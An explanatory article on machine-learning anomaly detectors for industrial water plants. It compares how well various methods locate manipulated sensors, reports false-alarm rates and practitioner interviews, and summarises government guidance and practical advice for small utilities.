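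| Detector | Right channel ranked first | Right channel in the top ten | Average position (share of all channels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 8% | 35% | 38% |
| PASAD | 18% | 47% | 30% |
| Convolutional network | 39% | 68% | 19% |
| Gated recurrent network | 30% | 72% | 14% |
| LSTM network | 24% | 66% | 17% |

An average position of 14% corresponds to about seventh place among SWaT's 51 channels. Autoregression and PASAD probably did worst because they model each channel separately, so they also flag channels that change when a PLC reacts to the attack.

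The team also adapted eight attribution methods, which estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. SHAP and LEMNA, for example, change the input slightly many times and fit a simple model to the results. A saliency map uses the network's gradients to calculate how strongly a small change in each input would raise the prediction error. These three methods were the best of the eight at the moment of the alarm, but they did worse than ranking by residuals, placing the manipulated channel 19% to 26% of the way down the ranking on average.

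Much of the error in these rankings comes from the timing of the alarm. The networks take 50 time steps as input. If the alarm comes early, most of those readings are still normal. If it comes late, the plant's reaction has already disturbed many channels. The rankings were usually most accurate for attacks that the detector flagged 50 to 99 steps after they began, but only 10 of the convolutional network's 103 detections fell in that period. When the input started exactly at the beginning of the attack, the attacked channel's average position in LEMNA's ranking for that network improved from 25% to 11%.

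An operator does not know when an attack began, so Fung and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation later on data from the historian, with different starting points. LEMNA worked about as well on attacks that the detector had missed, so the same search could help staff who discover damage when there was no alarm.

Some manipulations remained hard to trace even with the right starting point. LEMNA ranked manipulated sensors in the top 9% on average, but manipulated on/off actuators such as valves only in the top 25% to 29%. Small changes were harder to trace than large ones, and an operator is also less likely to notice small changes without help.

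Averaging the residuals, the saliency map and LEMNA, with extra weight on the last two for actuators, gave better rankings than any single method. The average worked best 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm. The researchers chose the weight and the delay using the same attacks they tested on, so the gain may be smaller at another plant.

They also asked seven people who work with control systems to rate how useful such lists would be, on a scale from 1 to 5. A list of 20 channels with a 10% chance of omitting the right one, roughly what the combined method achieves, scored 3.1. A list of two channels with a 40% chance of omitting it scored 2.0, and a display of all 34 channels in the example scored 2.4. Most participants were security engineers, consultants or managers, and only one supervised operators, so the scores are weak evidence of what control-room operators would want.

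### Explaining an alarm from the plant's context

A ranking does not show why a reading is wrong. GeCo, by Wolsing and colleagues, gives a readable equation for the channel that failed, and Woo and colleagues add what the plant was doing at the time. For each combination of actuator settings, they use normal ranges for 13 properties of a sensor's recent readings, such as the average, the slope and the amount of variation. GPT-5-mini, a language model, turns these ranges into short sentences about what the sensor should do when, for example, the inlet valve is open.

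After an alarm, the language model receives the sentences for the actuators that most affect the sensor and a summary of the current readings, then writes a short diagnosis. The numerical detector normally classifies the readings as normal or abnormal, but the language model does this when the detector cannot match the plant's current state to one it has learned.

The system's F1 score was 0.892 on SWaT, 0.583 on WADI and 0.733 on HAI. Woo and colleagues attribute the weaker results on WADI and HAI to the many combinations of actuator settings, which leave few normal examples of each. Their evidence for the system's diagnoses is a single SWaT attack, in which the attacker forced an inlet valve open and the tank overflowed. The system listed the inlet valve and the outlet pump as the main suspects, which would have sent an operator to the right place. They did not measure how often such diagnoses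 are correct or test them with operators.

### Attack, failure or planned change

Even an operator who knows which valve to check still has to find out why it misbehaved. Raman, Ahmed and Mathur (2021), in *Machine learning for intrusion detection in industrial control systems*, describe what happened when they built learned detectors for SWaT and ran some of them on the live plant. Four common methods trained without attack labels produced many false alerts:

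| Method | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | 64% |
| One-class support vector machine | 56% |
| Isolation forest | 49% |
| Nearest neighbours | 35% |

At a plant that is seldom attacked, these shares would be higher still.

Two other approaches raised no false alarms in the team's tests. A classifier trained on labelled attacks recognised more than 99.9% of the attacks it had learned but could not detect new ones. The other approach combined a small neural network for each flow meter and level sensor with a cumulative sum. It detected about 99.9% of the anomalies in those sensors but, like other single-sensor models, missed attacks that show up only in the relations between components.

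Detectors worked better when they used knowledge of the plant's design. One autoencoder for each of SWaT's six stages outperformed a single one for the whole plant. A later detector, AICrit, took the relations between components from the plant's diagrams and performed better still, but it raised false alarms at a 2020 exercise after being trained on data from 2015.

Raman and colleagues describe two alarms with ordinary causes. In the first, operators were letting one tank's level range from 250 to 1,000 millimetres, whereas in 2015 it had stayed between 800 and 1,000. In the second, an inlet valve that once took 7 to 9 seconds to open or close now took 12 to 15. There was no attack, but the valve was wearing out, and a maintenance team would want to know. Raman and colleagues recommend a separate check that reports such wear to operators, and automatic retraining when the data change.

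They consider it difficult to tell an attack from a fault. They believe the pattern of the residuals might reveal the cause, but they do not test this. Operators therefore need evidence from outside the detector, and it makes sense to check the most common harmless causes first. If many channels have been in alarm for hours, the detector's reference for normal behaviour may be outdated. Operators can then check the record of planned work and changed set points. If neither explains the alarm, someone has to inspect the equipment.

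That inspection should not rely on the operator's screen, since the intruders in the 2026 US cases altered such displays. In their 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings, and what they can see and hear at the machine.

There may be little time for these checks. Raman and colleagues compared four tests during live attacks on SWaT, and the fastest, forecasting combined with a cumulative sum, raised the alarm in less than nine seconds. Finding the cause takes much longer, so operators have to decide in advance what to do while it is still unknown.

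### What practitioners want and what holds them back

Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025), in *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, interviewed 18 practitioners who protect such systems to find out why AI detectors are rarely used even though they can detect attacks. The interviewees' work included raising alarms, coordinating the operators' response and analysing past data to improve the alarm rules. They often struggled with tasks beyond detection, especially diagnosis, and the researchers propose designing AI tools for those tasks.

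Researchers who interviewed engineers, vendors and consultants listed several barriers in a 2024 summary, including limited data collection, low trust in vendors' technology, regulation and a lack of technical capability. Limited data collection leaves a learned detector with too little to train on.

False alarms give practitioners a practical reason for distrust. Three of the seven people in the earlier survey complained of them, and one called them "wild goose chases". The likely result, described in the January 2026 paper *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector*, is that operators and maintenance technicians switch a system off the first time it gives a wrong answer they cannot explain. Fung and colleagues recommend interactive pilot projects in which practitioners can see how the model works. A pilot would also show how many alarms the detector raises on the plant's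 own data, which no published benchmark can show.

### What the government guidance asks of owners

The guidance from CISA and its partners covers machine learning and language models in any industrial setting. Under it, owners should first consider whether an established tool would meet the need. If they use AI, people remain responsible for safety. Operators and engineers should take part in important decisions, and AI should not actively control equipment without a person in the loop. If a system only makes recommendations, owners can feed its output into their existing change-management process.

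The agencies state that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Woo and colleagues' system would be compatible with this guidance if it only gave advice, but not if its assessment of an unfamiliar state triggered a shutdown. The agencies also leave open whether current explanation techniques are good enough for industrial plants.

Under the guidance, owners should know where their training data are, who can change them and whether a vendor can reach them from abroad. Process readings that a plant would normally keep only briefly can survive in a trained model and reveal how the plant operates. The guidance also favours having the plant send data out to the detector, so that the detector has no permanent connection into the control network that an intruder could use.

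Owners should test the AI system away from the live plant first, log its inputs and outputs, and set the level of performance below which the plant goes back to running without it. Staff need to keep the manual skills to run the plant that way. Incident plans should cover failures of the system and attacks on it.

Someone also needs the authority to act on an alarm. SANS's *SEC595*, a course page from a security training organisation, reports that teams lose time during incidents because they are unsure who leads the response and who may isolate the control system. Isolating a controller can stop the water supply, so a security analyst should not have to make that decision alone. An owner can name the person with this authority for each shift before the detector goes live.

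### What a small utility can manage

The guidance is written for companies with AI specialists, a cybersecurity team and regular audits, but many plants have none of these. *Cybersecurity Practices in Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, an October 2026 study of Croatian system integrators, cites interviews in which professionals said employers had added security work to existing jobs without adequate training. According to SANS, only about one in eight organisations can monitor every stage of an attack on a control system, and coverage is weakest at the controllers and field devices, which a process detector depends on.

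For a small utility, a learned detector is therefore a poor first purchase. The intruders in the 2026 US cases didn't need a software flaw because they could connect to exposed controllers with the vendor's ordinary configuration software. Taking those controllers off the public internet blocks that route without producing alarms that someone has to interpret. Practising manual operation also helps, whatever the cause of a failure.

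A utility that still wants a detector could start with a few tanks or pressures where an error would be dangerous, using one simple model per sensor. Raman and colleagues' results support this choice, and PASAD's trial in a paper factory showed that such a model can run on very cheap hardware. These models miss contradictions between sensors, and the utility would probably depend on a contractor to retrain them. The contract should state who answers an alarm at night.

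### Questions for a builder or vendor

1. How many alarms a day does the detector raise on our own normal data? In Raman and colleagues' tests, between a third and two thirds of alerts from four common methods were false.
2. What happens when we change a set point or a valve slows down, and who retrains the model? Both caused false alarms at SWaT within five years.
3. How often does the list of suspects include the right channel, and does that hold for on/off valves? Ranking by residuals put the right channel first in at most 39% of cases, and valves were among the hardest to trace.
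4. Can our staff check an alarm without using the readings that the detector uses? Attackers altered operators' displays in the 2026 intrusions.
5. Where do our data go, can the product run without a connection to your servers, and can we switch its AI features off? CISA and its partners advise owners to settle these points with vendors.
6. Will you run a pilot here before we buy, with the people who will answer the alarms? Practitioners' low trust in vendor technology was one of the barriers in the 2025 interviews.
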